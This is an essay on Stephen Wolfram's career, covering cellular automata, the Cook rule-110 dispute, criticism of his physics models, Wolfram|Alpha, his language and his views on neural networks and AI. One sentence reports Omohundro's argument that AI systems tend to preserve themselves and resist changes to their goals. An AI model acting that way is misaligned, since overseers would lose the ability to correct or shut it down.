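One universal rule among 256 is good evidence that universality is easy to reach, but it doesn't show that nearly everything complicated has reached it. Rule 30 looks more random than rule 110, but the book has no proof that rule 30 is universal. Logicians had also known since the 1950s of problems that no computer can solve but that are easier than predicting a universal machine. Wolfram's "almost all" allows for these and makes the principle hard to refute. He also conjectured that a Turing machine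 with two states and three symbols is universal, and in 2007 Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won $25,000 from him for proving it.

### The dispute over Cook's proof

Nobody disputes that Cook proved the theorem. In the abstract of *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Cook calls it a conjecture that Wolfram made in 1985 and that he himself proved while assisting with the book. Wolfram writes in a note in the book, reprinted in the forum post *Wolfram Research v Cook*, that Cook became convinced after a few months that a proof was impossible, and that Wolfram insisted he continue. Cook had the main elements of the proof by 1994.

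Cook left the company in 1998 and presented the result that year at a Santa Fe Institute conference. Wolfram took legal action, arguing that Cook had agreed not to publish before the book came out. This account comes from Jim Giles's 2002 profile of Wolfram in Nature, as quoted in *CAs, rule 110, NKS, and the wolfram vs cook lawsuit* (vznuri, 2002), a post to a logic mailing list. The post also reproduces a Los Angeles court notice dated 31 August, apparently from 2000. The notice concerns a request for documents from Caltech, where Cook was by then a student, so the main suit may have started earlier or somewhere else. The conference volume came out without Cook's paper, and its editors wrote that they regretted the omission. Shalizi says that he and his co-authors were also threatened for citing Cook's proof, and that the company called even the proof's existence a trade secret. Cook published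 the proof in 2004 in Complex Systems, the journal Wolfram had founded.

Cook told Giles that he could not discuss the matter for legal reasons, and Wolfram called it "regrettable and best forgotten". A Wolfram employee who asked around inside the company gave a fuller defence, which the forum post also reprints. By his account, Cook was paid to find the proof, agreed not to publish it and then did so anyway. Another commenter there replied that the contract was never the issue. No money was involved, and in the main text of the book Wolfram wrote of "several years of work" on the proof without naming Cook. The contract probably supported Wolfram's position, but it is hard to see how early publication could have harmed him beyond spoiling an announcement.

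### The reviews and Wolfram's replies

Most of the expert reviewers complained that the book lacked novelty. Wolfram had described his finding that simple programs can behave in complicated ways as one of the more important discoveries in the history of theoretical science. Leo Kadanoff, a physicist at the University of Chicago who reviewed the book for Physics Today, concluded that it contained no new kind of science. J. Doyne Farmer, who had organised a conference on automata with Wolfram in 1983, was blunter, writing in *Scientific credit where it's due* (2002) that an expert would find little new in the book. He thought rule 110 might be the only original and significant result, but even there he pointed to an earlier proof for a rule almost as simple and to Cook's contribution.

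Shalizi traced the idea that simple rules have complicated consequences through Turing, Andrey Kolmogorov, Herbert Simon and Robert May, and objected that the book has no proper references. He also objected to Wolfram's method of counting a pattern as complex if it looks interesting and passes standard tests for randomness, and of treating a program that reproduces how something looks as an explanation of it. A program that draws leopard spots doesn't show that real spots form the same way, or explain why polar bears have none.

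Some reviews were kinder. Cohn (2002), writing for the Mathematical Association of America, called the book "a remarkable piece of experimental mathematics" and recommended it despite its flaws.

Scott Aaronson, then a graduate student at Berkeley, gave the most technical criticism. In the chapter on physics, Wolfram proposed that space is a vast network of nodes and that a fixed rule keeps replacing small pieces of it. He wanted the rule to be causally invariant, meaning that the network of causes and effects is the same whatever order the replacements happen in. He relied on this property to obtain special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events. To allow for quantum mechanics, he supposed that particles that have met stay joined by long-range threads. Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, argued that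 these ideas can't all be true together.

His argument uses a game. Alice and Bob are far apart and cannot communicate. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit. If both receive a 1, they win by giving different answers; otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. By Bell's theorem, players whose answers depend only on their own bit and on information they shared beforehand win at most 75% of the time. With entangled particles they can win about 85% of the time, and experiments have confirmed that the 75% limit can be exceeded this way.

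If the game is played inside Wolfram's network, relativity requires that one permissible order of updates finishes Alice's answer before anything touches Bob's bit. In that order, her answer can't depend on his bit. Another order finishes Bob's answer first, so his answer can't depend on her bit. Under causal invariance, both orders give the same answers. Each answer therefore depends only on the player's own bit and the shared information, and the players are back at 75% even with the threads.

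Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied by email that a single update might cover both ends of a thread, so that neither measurement came first. Aaronson answered that such an update would be one event for some observers and two events at different times for others, which would single out the first group and violate relativity. Aaronson's argument seems to have been the stronger one. He was too pessimistic, however, about Wolfram's suggestion of studying hard problems by analysing every small Turing machine. He doubted that anyone could do this even for machines with five states and two symbols, but in 2024 an online collaboration worked out which of those machines stop when started on a blank tape. That is a narrower task than the one Wolfram had in mind, but it is the case Aaronson used as his example.

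Wolfram rarely answered his critics directly. He had written in the book that writing more modestly would have sacrificed too much clarity. He later recalled being surprised that nearly all the hostility came from physicists, and thought they feared losing what they had built with traditional mathematics. He also mentioned a graduate student, presumably Aaronson, "launching their career" by proving his physics wrong, but didn't address the proof. He wrote that he often had little to say except that he didn't share a critic's convictions, or that the critic should read the notes.

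### The Physics Project

Wolfram went back to the network model in 2004 but got stuck because he found hardly any interesting rules that were causally invariant. He then turned to other projects, and some physicists told him not to pursue this one. Two younger people, Max Piskunov and Jonathan Gorard, changed his mind. Piskunov, a physics graduate from Moscow, had been coming to Wolfram's summer school since 2014 to work on network models. Gorard, a mathematician who became a graduate student at Cambridge, first came in 2017.

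In September 2018 Wolfram found a simpler formulation, based on the transformation rules he had used since SMP but with symbols that had no meaning. Piskunov wrote fast code for it. On a long walk in the summer of 2019, Gorard suggested that the rules might not need causal invariance, because observers could in effect supply it by how they analyse what they see. Wolfram was sceptical at first, but by the end of the walk he was willing to go ahead. Gorard also made the mathematics of the link to gravity more rigorous. They launched the project on 14 April 2020, a month late because of the pandemic, with a 448-page paper by Wolfram and two shorter ones by Gorard.

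In these models the universe is a collection of relations between otherwise featureless elements, and a rule rewrites the relations. One of the standard examples is

{{x,y},{x,z}} → {{x,z},{x,w},{y,w},{z,w}}

It applies to any two relations that begin with the same element, and w stands for a new element. Start with {{1,2},{1,3}}. Matching gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, and the new element is 4. The two old relations disappear and the result is

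{{1,3},{1,4},{2,4},{3,4}}

Only {1,3} and {1,4} now share a first element, but the rule can take them in either order. One order gives {{1,4},{1,5},{3,5},{4,5},{2,4},{3,4}} and the other gives {{1,3},{1,5},{4,5},{3,5},{2,4},{3,4}}. These networks differ however we label the elements, so after two steps there is more than one possible history.

Space is meant to emerge after a huge number of such steps. If the number of elements within n links of a given element grows like n³, the network is roughly three-dimensional. Energy corresponds to the amount of rewriting activity. Wolfram and Gorard claim that, under certain assumptions, the large-scale structure obeys Einstein's equations for gravity regardless of the exact rule, much as many different rules for colliding particles produce the same fluid flow.

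To model quantum mechanics, they keep all the histories in a "multiway graph". Two states are neighbours in "branchial space" if they branched from the same earlier state. A quantum amplitude is a complex number with a size and a phase. Wolfram takes the size from the number of paths that lead to a state, and the phase from the state's position in branchial space. He also argues that one can translate a standard quantum circuit into a multiway graph. This shows that the formalism can describe quantum mechanics, but not that a simple rule produces it.

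The branching avoids Aaronson's proof. He had assumed that each update acts on one definite network, and he suggested in 2002 that this was the assumption to drop. Wolfram had ruled out multiway systems in the book because he wanted a single history. When many histories are kept together, Alice and Bob no longer have one predetermined pair of answers. But avoiding the contradiction doesn't ensure that the models yield the correct probabilities, such as the 85%, which they still have to do.

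Physicists made a similar complaint about the project as a whole. In Scientific American in May 2020, Adam Becker reported that Daniel Harlow of MIT considered its successes qualitative at best, whereas experimenters have confirmed existing theories to many decimal places. Aaronson told Becker that the framework was so flexible that it could be made to fit almost any fact about physics afterwards. To predict a number such as the mass of the electron, Wolfram would need a specific rule and a way to find particles in the network it makes, and he had neither. In *The Wolfram Physics Project*, an update two weeks after the launch, Wolfram acknowledged that he didn't yet know how the spin of an electron would arise. He guesses that the electron has a radius of about 10⁻⁸¹ metres, which is far smaller than the estimate in his first paper and far too small for any foreseeable experiment to probe.

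A year after the launch, in the Wolfram Institute's *The Wolfram Physics Project*, Wolfram was "completely certain" that the project was on the right track, but he conceded that predictions that present-day experiments could test would be hard to find. His best hope was that space might not have exactly three dimensions everywhere, and that an early universe with many more had left traces in the distribution of galaxies. He also reported that fairly small networks could reproduce simulations of merging black holes, which would be useful even if space is continuous.

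The Wolfram Institute, a nonprofit he set up after the launch, now supports this kind of research. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Physics Project Publications & Related Research* lists dozens of later papers, many by Gorard and Xerxes Arsiwalla, a physicist who joined through the 2020 summer school. Nearly all the entries for 2025 are student projects. One involves a quantum optics kit, but none of the titles refers to a prediction checked against a measurement.

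Wolfram has lately spent more time on biology. In a 2024 essay he started with a simple cellular automaton, changed its rule at random, and kept each change that didn't shorten the life of the pattern it grew. Long-lived and elaborate patterns evolved. Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, published on 23 October, calls the general study of such systems "ruliobiology". He argues that natural selection alone doesn't explain the variety of living forms, and that computational irreducibility supplies the raw material on which selection acts. Shalizi had objected in his review that Wolfram ignored adaptation, which these models do include. But Wolfram says they aren't meant to describe any particular organism, so they can't explain a specific trait such as the leopard's spots either.

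## Neural networks, Marvin Minsky and Wolfram|Alpha, 1979 to 2026

Wolfram met Marvin Minsky in about 1979, when he went to see Richard Feynman one weekend to discuss physics. Minsky, who had started the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT with John McCarthy, was also visiting Feynman and kept changing the subject. In *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)*, Wolfram (2016) remembers a drive through Pasadena during which Minsky pointed out everything an AI would have to work out to drive the car. The two were friends until Minsky died in January 2016.

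### The failed experiments

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training uses examples to adjust the strengths until the network gives the right outputs. Minsky wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis on such networks, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of a simple kind called the perceptron.

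A single unit cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b is greater than a threshold t. Two 0s must give 0, so t can't be negative. A single 1 must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so two 1s give 1 when they should give 0. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but many people took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* to show that no neural network could do anything interesting, and by Wolfram's account research nearly stopped.

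Wolfram's own interest came from SMP, whose rules applied only to expressions that fitted a pattern exactly. In 1980 he wondered whether a "fuzzy" kind of matching might be closer to human thinking. In his 2016 talk on his life in technology, he said that he worked on neural networks in 1980 and couldn't get them to do anything interesting. The personal notes at the end of *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) suggest a different order of events. There he writes that in 1980 he thought of neural networks as rough models of brains, not as a way to do fuzzy matching. Trying to understand what was essential about them helped lead him to cellular automata in 1981. He simulated neural networks only after hearing that physicists were modelling them with statistical mechanics, and he got nothing useful out of the simulations, in practice or in theory.

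That line of research took off with a 1982 paper by John Hopfield of Caltech, so the simulations probably date from 1982 or later, and only the idea from 1980. Wolfram doesn't give the size of his networks or the tasks he set them. In 1985 he tried a cellular automaton whose rule varied from place to place, to see whether it could learn. That failed too, and he put the idea aside for almost forty years.

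### Conversations with Minsky

Wolfram says he discussed every major project of his life with Minsky, from SMP to the Wolfram Language. They had both studied very small Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along a tape and reads one symbol at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With two states and two symbols, the table has four entries, each with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible instructions, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible machines.

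In about 1961 Minsky and Daniel Bobrow worked out the behaviour of all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. Most repeat themselves and a few make nested patterns. Minsky told Wolfram years later that after all that effort he hadn't felt like going further. In 1991 Wolfram tried two states and three symbols, and found a few machines with highly complex behaviour. He thinks Minsky came extremely close to the main discovery of *A New Kind of Science*. But there are 12⁶ machines with three symbols, 729 times as many as with two, and checking them would have been difficult with a 1961 computer.

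Minsky also designed a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols in 1962. Yurii Rogozhin published one with four states and six symbols in 1996, slightly smaller by the usual measure of states times symbols. Wolfram nevertheless claims that Minsky's remained the simplest known, "essentially unbroken", until Wolfram published one with two states and five symbols in 2002. Minsky didn't mind losing the record, and later joined the committee for Wolfram's prize on the machine with two states and three symbols.

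Wolfram also benefited from Minsky's work in a more practical way. In 1961 Minsky had a student write a program for symbolic integration, the first of a series of MIT projects that led to Macsyma. Wolfram was less sure what to make of Minsky's theories of the mind, which he found somewhere between psychology and philosophy. Minsky gave him drafts of *The Society of Mind*, and Wolfram thought the ideas needed Minsky there to defend them.

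### Thinking Machines and Steve Omohundro

Minsky's student Danny Hillis founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, a computer he hoped would solve problems of common-sense reasoning. He planned for a million small processors and started with 64,000. In *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* (1989), Hillis recalls that Feynman, who was working there for the summer, invited Hopfield to give the company's first seminar. Feynman then worked out how to run Hopfield's networks with one processor per neuron.

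Wolfram was also a consultant, so he was close to one of the best machines of the time for neural networks. He used it for fluid simulations, which Hillis says Wolfram first suggested in 1984. On a square grid, the simulated flow depends on the direction of the grid lines, but others had recently shown that this effect disappears at large scales on a hexagonal grid, where particles can move in six directions. Wolfram's film of turbulent flow on a hexagonal grid helped persuade the company to add hardware for ordinary numerical work. Wolfram says, presumably as a joke, that his most important contribution was to suggest flashing lights, after he and Hillis saw the film *WarGames*.

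Steve Omohundro, a physicist turned computer scientist, co-designed the machine's StarLisp programming language and then went to Illinois. He says in *Scientific Contributions* that he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research, and Edge's *Steve Omohundro* repeats this. *A Study in Complexity*, a press profile of Wolfram, mentions only the physicist Norman Packard as having helped set it up. Both men may well have helped, but the evidence for Omohundro's part comes mainly from his own biography. His work on Mathematica is better documented, since the 1988 press releases also credit him with the three-dimensional graphics.

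Unlike Wolfram, Omohundro kept working on machine learning. In 1987 he published a paper in Wolfram's journal, Complex Systems, on ordinary algorithms that could do the work of neural networks much faster. He later wrote about AI safety. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) he argued that, unless their designers prevent it, AI systems will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and protect their goals from change, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

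### A judgement that didn't last

In a note to *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram Science's *History [of ideas about thinking]*, Wolfram wrote that neural networks had succeeded mostly on tasks that needed only a fairly simple extension of standard probabilistic models. He thought this was probably because researchers relied on traditional mathematics.

This was a reasonable description of the 1990s, but the diagnosis was wrong. When neural networks became much better at recognising images in 2011 and 2012, researchers were still training them with calculus, but with far more data, faster chips and larger networks. Wolfram had included a minimal network of his own in the book, but he didn't develop it.

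### From the Principle of Computational Equivalence to Wolfram|Alpha

Wolfram had wanted since childhood to make the world's factual knowledge computable, and for years he assumed this would take a machine that worked like a brain. The Principle of Computational Equivalence changed his mind. He reasoned that if the principle was right, there could be no sharp line between intelligence and mere computation, so a large enough collection of data and algorithms might answer questions without imitating a brain.

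The conclusion was right, but it doesn't follow from the principle, which doesn't cover how hard it is to interpret an English question. A program called LUNAR was more direct evidence, because in the early 1970s it had answered geologists' English questions about Moon rocks from a database. The principle probably gave Wolfram the confidence to try the same thing for every subject at once. Many of his managers expected another WolframTones, a service that composed ringtones with cellular automata and sold almost none. He was the only investor, so he went ahead anyway.

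Take the query "mass of Mercury / mass of the Moon". The system first has to parse it. Mercury can be a planet, a chemical element or a Roman god, and the program picks the likeliest reading, here the planet, and offers the user the others. It then translates the words into a symbolic expression, which in the Wolfram Language looks roughly like this:

`Entity["Planet", "Mercury"]["Mass"] / Entity["PlanetaryMoon", "Moon"]["Mass"]`

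Next it looks up both masses in data that the company's staff have collected and checked, and finds about 3.30 × 10²³ kg and 7.35 × 10²² kg. It divides them, cancels the units and displays about 4.5, usually with some related facts. Because it calculates the ratio, Wolfram|Alpha can also answer questions that nobody has asked before, whereas a search engine would have to find a page that already gave the answer.

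Wolfram|Alpha opened on 15 May 2009, live on internet television, about an hour after a forecast that a tornado was heading for the building. Its error message quoted the film *2001*, "I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that". Microsoft soon connected the service to its search engine Bing. The start-up that made Siri used it too, and after Apple bought Siri, Wolfram|Alpha answered many of the assistant's factual questions, though Siri also relied on other services.

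Wolfram|Alpha's main limit is coverage. Someone has to collect and structure the data for each subject, and the parser works best on short phrases. A question outside these limits gets either no answer or an answer to a different question. It can't summarise a novel or keep up a conversation. But when it interprets a question correctly, it seldom gets the arithmetic wrong.

### The Wolfram Language

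In the early 1990s Wolfram planned to sell the language inside Mathematica separately, under the name M. Sergey Brin, later a co-founder of Google, worked on it as an intern in 1993. The plan lapsed because nobody had settled on a name or a way to distribute it. Wolfram revived it after Wolfram|Alpha, partly because he was fed up with people thinking of Mathematica as a "math thing" when, by his estimate, 90% of it was something else. In 2014 the company began promoting the Wolfram Language as a separate product. Programmers using the language can work with facts from Wolfram|Alpha's database as directly as with numbers.

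The most common criticism is that the language is proprietary. David Joyner and William Stein, who worked on the free mathematics system Sage, argued in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in 2007 that mathematicians can't fully check a proof that depends on code they aren't allowed to read. In 2018 the economist Paul Romer explained why he had given up Mathematica for Python and the free notebook program Jupyter, saying he trusted the open-source community more. Jon McLoone of Wolfram Research replied to such critics in 2019 that a coherent language needs central design and that sales pay for work volunteers would not do.

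The language seems unusually consistent for its size, which supports McLoone's first point. But consistency doesn't help a reader who has no licence and wants to rerun a published calculation. Wolfram Research has offered free access on the web since 2016, which makes the language easier to try but doesn't make its source code open. Python has become the standard language of machine learning, surely in part because it is free.

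### ChatGPT and a change of mind

In 2015 Wolfram Research released an image identifier, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. Wolfram sent Minsky a link with the message "I never thought neural networks would actually work… but…", though they never got to talk about it.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Wolfram wrote one of the most widely read explanations of it, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (February 2023). A language model calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Wolfram could not fully explain why this produces sensible essays. He guessed that human language follows simpler rules than people had realised, that the network learns them from its training examples, and that writing an essay therefore takes less computation than it seems to. This let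 him accept the success of neural networks without giving up computational irreducibility, since he still expected them to fail at long exact calculations.

In March 2023 Wolfram Research released a plugin that let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, or programs in the Wolfram Language, and use the results in its replies. OpenAI dropped plugins the following year, but Wolfram still argues that language models should use outside tools for exact computation. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said that language models, like people, can't run code in their heads, and that his technology is the best thing for them to call on "by a rather large margin". Using an outside tool for exact work is sensible, but the ranking is the opinion of someone who sells the technology, and he offered no comparison with Python, which the leading chatbots could already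 run.

In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram answers "inevitably and firmly no" to the question of whether AI can solve everything, because no predictor can get around computational irreducibility. This limit applies to human scientists too, so it doesn't show that people will keep an advantage over AI. In November 2024 he publicly debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it.

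### Learning by random mutation

In August 2024 Wolfram returned to his 1985 idea. He wanted to know how much of a neural network he could remove and still have something that learns. In one experiment he used a grid in which each cell applies either AND or XOR to two neighbouring values in the row above. (AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1.) The top row contains a single 1, and the pattern's lifetime is the number of rows it survives before all the values are 0. The first 1 feeds two cells in the next row, each of which also receives a 0. The pattern dies there if both cells are AND, because only an XOR cell passes the 1 on.

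The aim was a lifetime of exactly 30. Wolfram's program picked a cell at random, switched it from AND to XOR or back, and ran the grid again. The program kept the switch if the new lifetime was no further from 30 than the old one, and undid it otherwise. Then it picked another cell. The lifetime stayed the same for long stretches while harmless switches accumulated, and then suddenly jumped. The run that Wolfram describes reached 30 after 1,705 switches, of which 780 contributed to the final grid.

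He used the same method to teach a grid a simple function of x. The position of the 1 in the top row stood for x, and the position of the 1 in the bottom row stood for the answer. After 50,000 mutations the grid came close to the function. Always making the single best change did worse, because the search soon got stuck. This approach was also slow. A grid of n × n cells has about n² possible switches, and testing each one means running about n² cells, so every step takes about n⁴ operations. Ordinary neural networks avoid this work by using calculus to find the effect of every connection strength in one backward pass.

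Most of the successful grids look like a jumble. Wolfram concludes that machine learning finds complicated processes that happen to give the right result, much as a builder might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He doesn't think it builds mechanisms. He therefore expects that nobody will find a general explanation of how trained networks work that people can follow.

The experiments show that a very simple system can learn without calculus or continuous numbers. They are weaker evidence about why trained networks are hard to understand, because the jumble may come from Wolfram's search method, which keeps every harmless change and so is bound to collect clutter. When he started from a uniform grid and always made the best single change, he got a solution to the lifetime problem that he calls "mechanical". Researchers have also found clear mechanisms inside real neural networks.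 In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network, built like a language model, that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 (as on a clock with 113 hours). They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. Wolfram allows for "pockets" of order like this, but his experiments on small grids can't show how much of a large network they cover.

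His publishing company brought the essay out as a $4.99 e-book, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2025), on 28 October 2025.

### Version 15 and the future of mathematics

The company had meanwhile been building language models into its own products. It introduced notebooks with a chat function in 2023 and a paid assistant in late 2024. In *Useful to the Point of Being Revolutionary*, Wolfram presented the assistant as a way to turn words into computation. Version 15, released on 16 June 2026, has an AI assistant in every notebook, and the basic level needs no extra subscription. A user types a request, which can be vague, and a language model answers with Wolfram Language code. The user can read the code to see how the model interpreted the request, then insert it into the notebook and run it. Version 15 also lets outside AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex use the Wolfram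 system on the same computer.

In *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica*, Wolfram (2026) calls AI's success at coding "remarkable, and unexpected", but says it matters less to his company than to the makers of traditional languages. His language already has more than 7,000 built-in functions for tasks that take long programs in other languages, and he says he can type code in it faster than he could describe what he wants in English. That is believable of the language's designer, but most people aren't fluent in it, and a model that writes Python, which is free, may give them a reason not to learn it. Wolfram's best counterargument is that short, readable code is easier to check, which matters more when a machine has written it.

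He made a similar argument about mathematics that autumn, when AI systems were already solving long-standing open problems. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), published on 28 September, Wolfram recalls that in 1988 some people thought Mathematica would make mathematics pointless. Mathematica took over symbolic integration, and mathematicians moved on to harder things. He finds AI most useful for searching the literature by theme and for connecting results that nobody had put together. He thinks mathematics is great because of its questions, and that those will still come from human imagination.

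The comparison with 1988 is weaker than Wolfram suggests. Mathematica worked out integrals that a mathematician had typed in, whereas Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that language models can now produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help. They agree with Wolfram that mathematicians won't become obsolete, but they expect the profession to change a great deal. They want hiring departments to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and to give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination.
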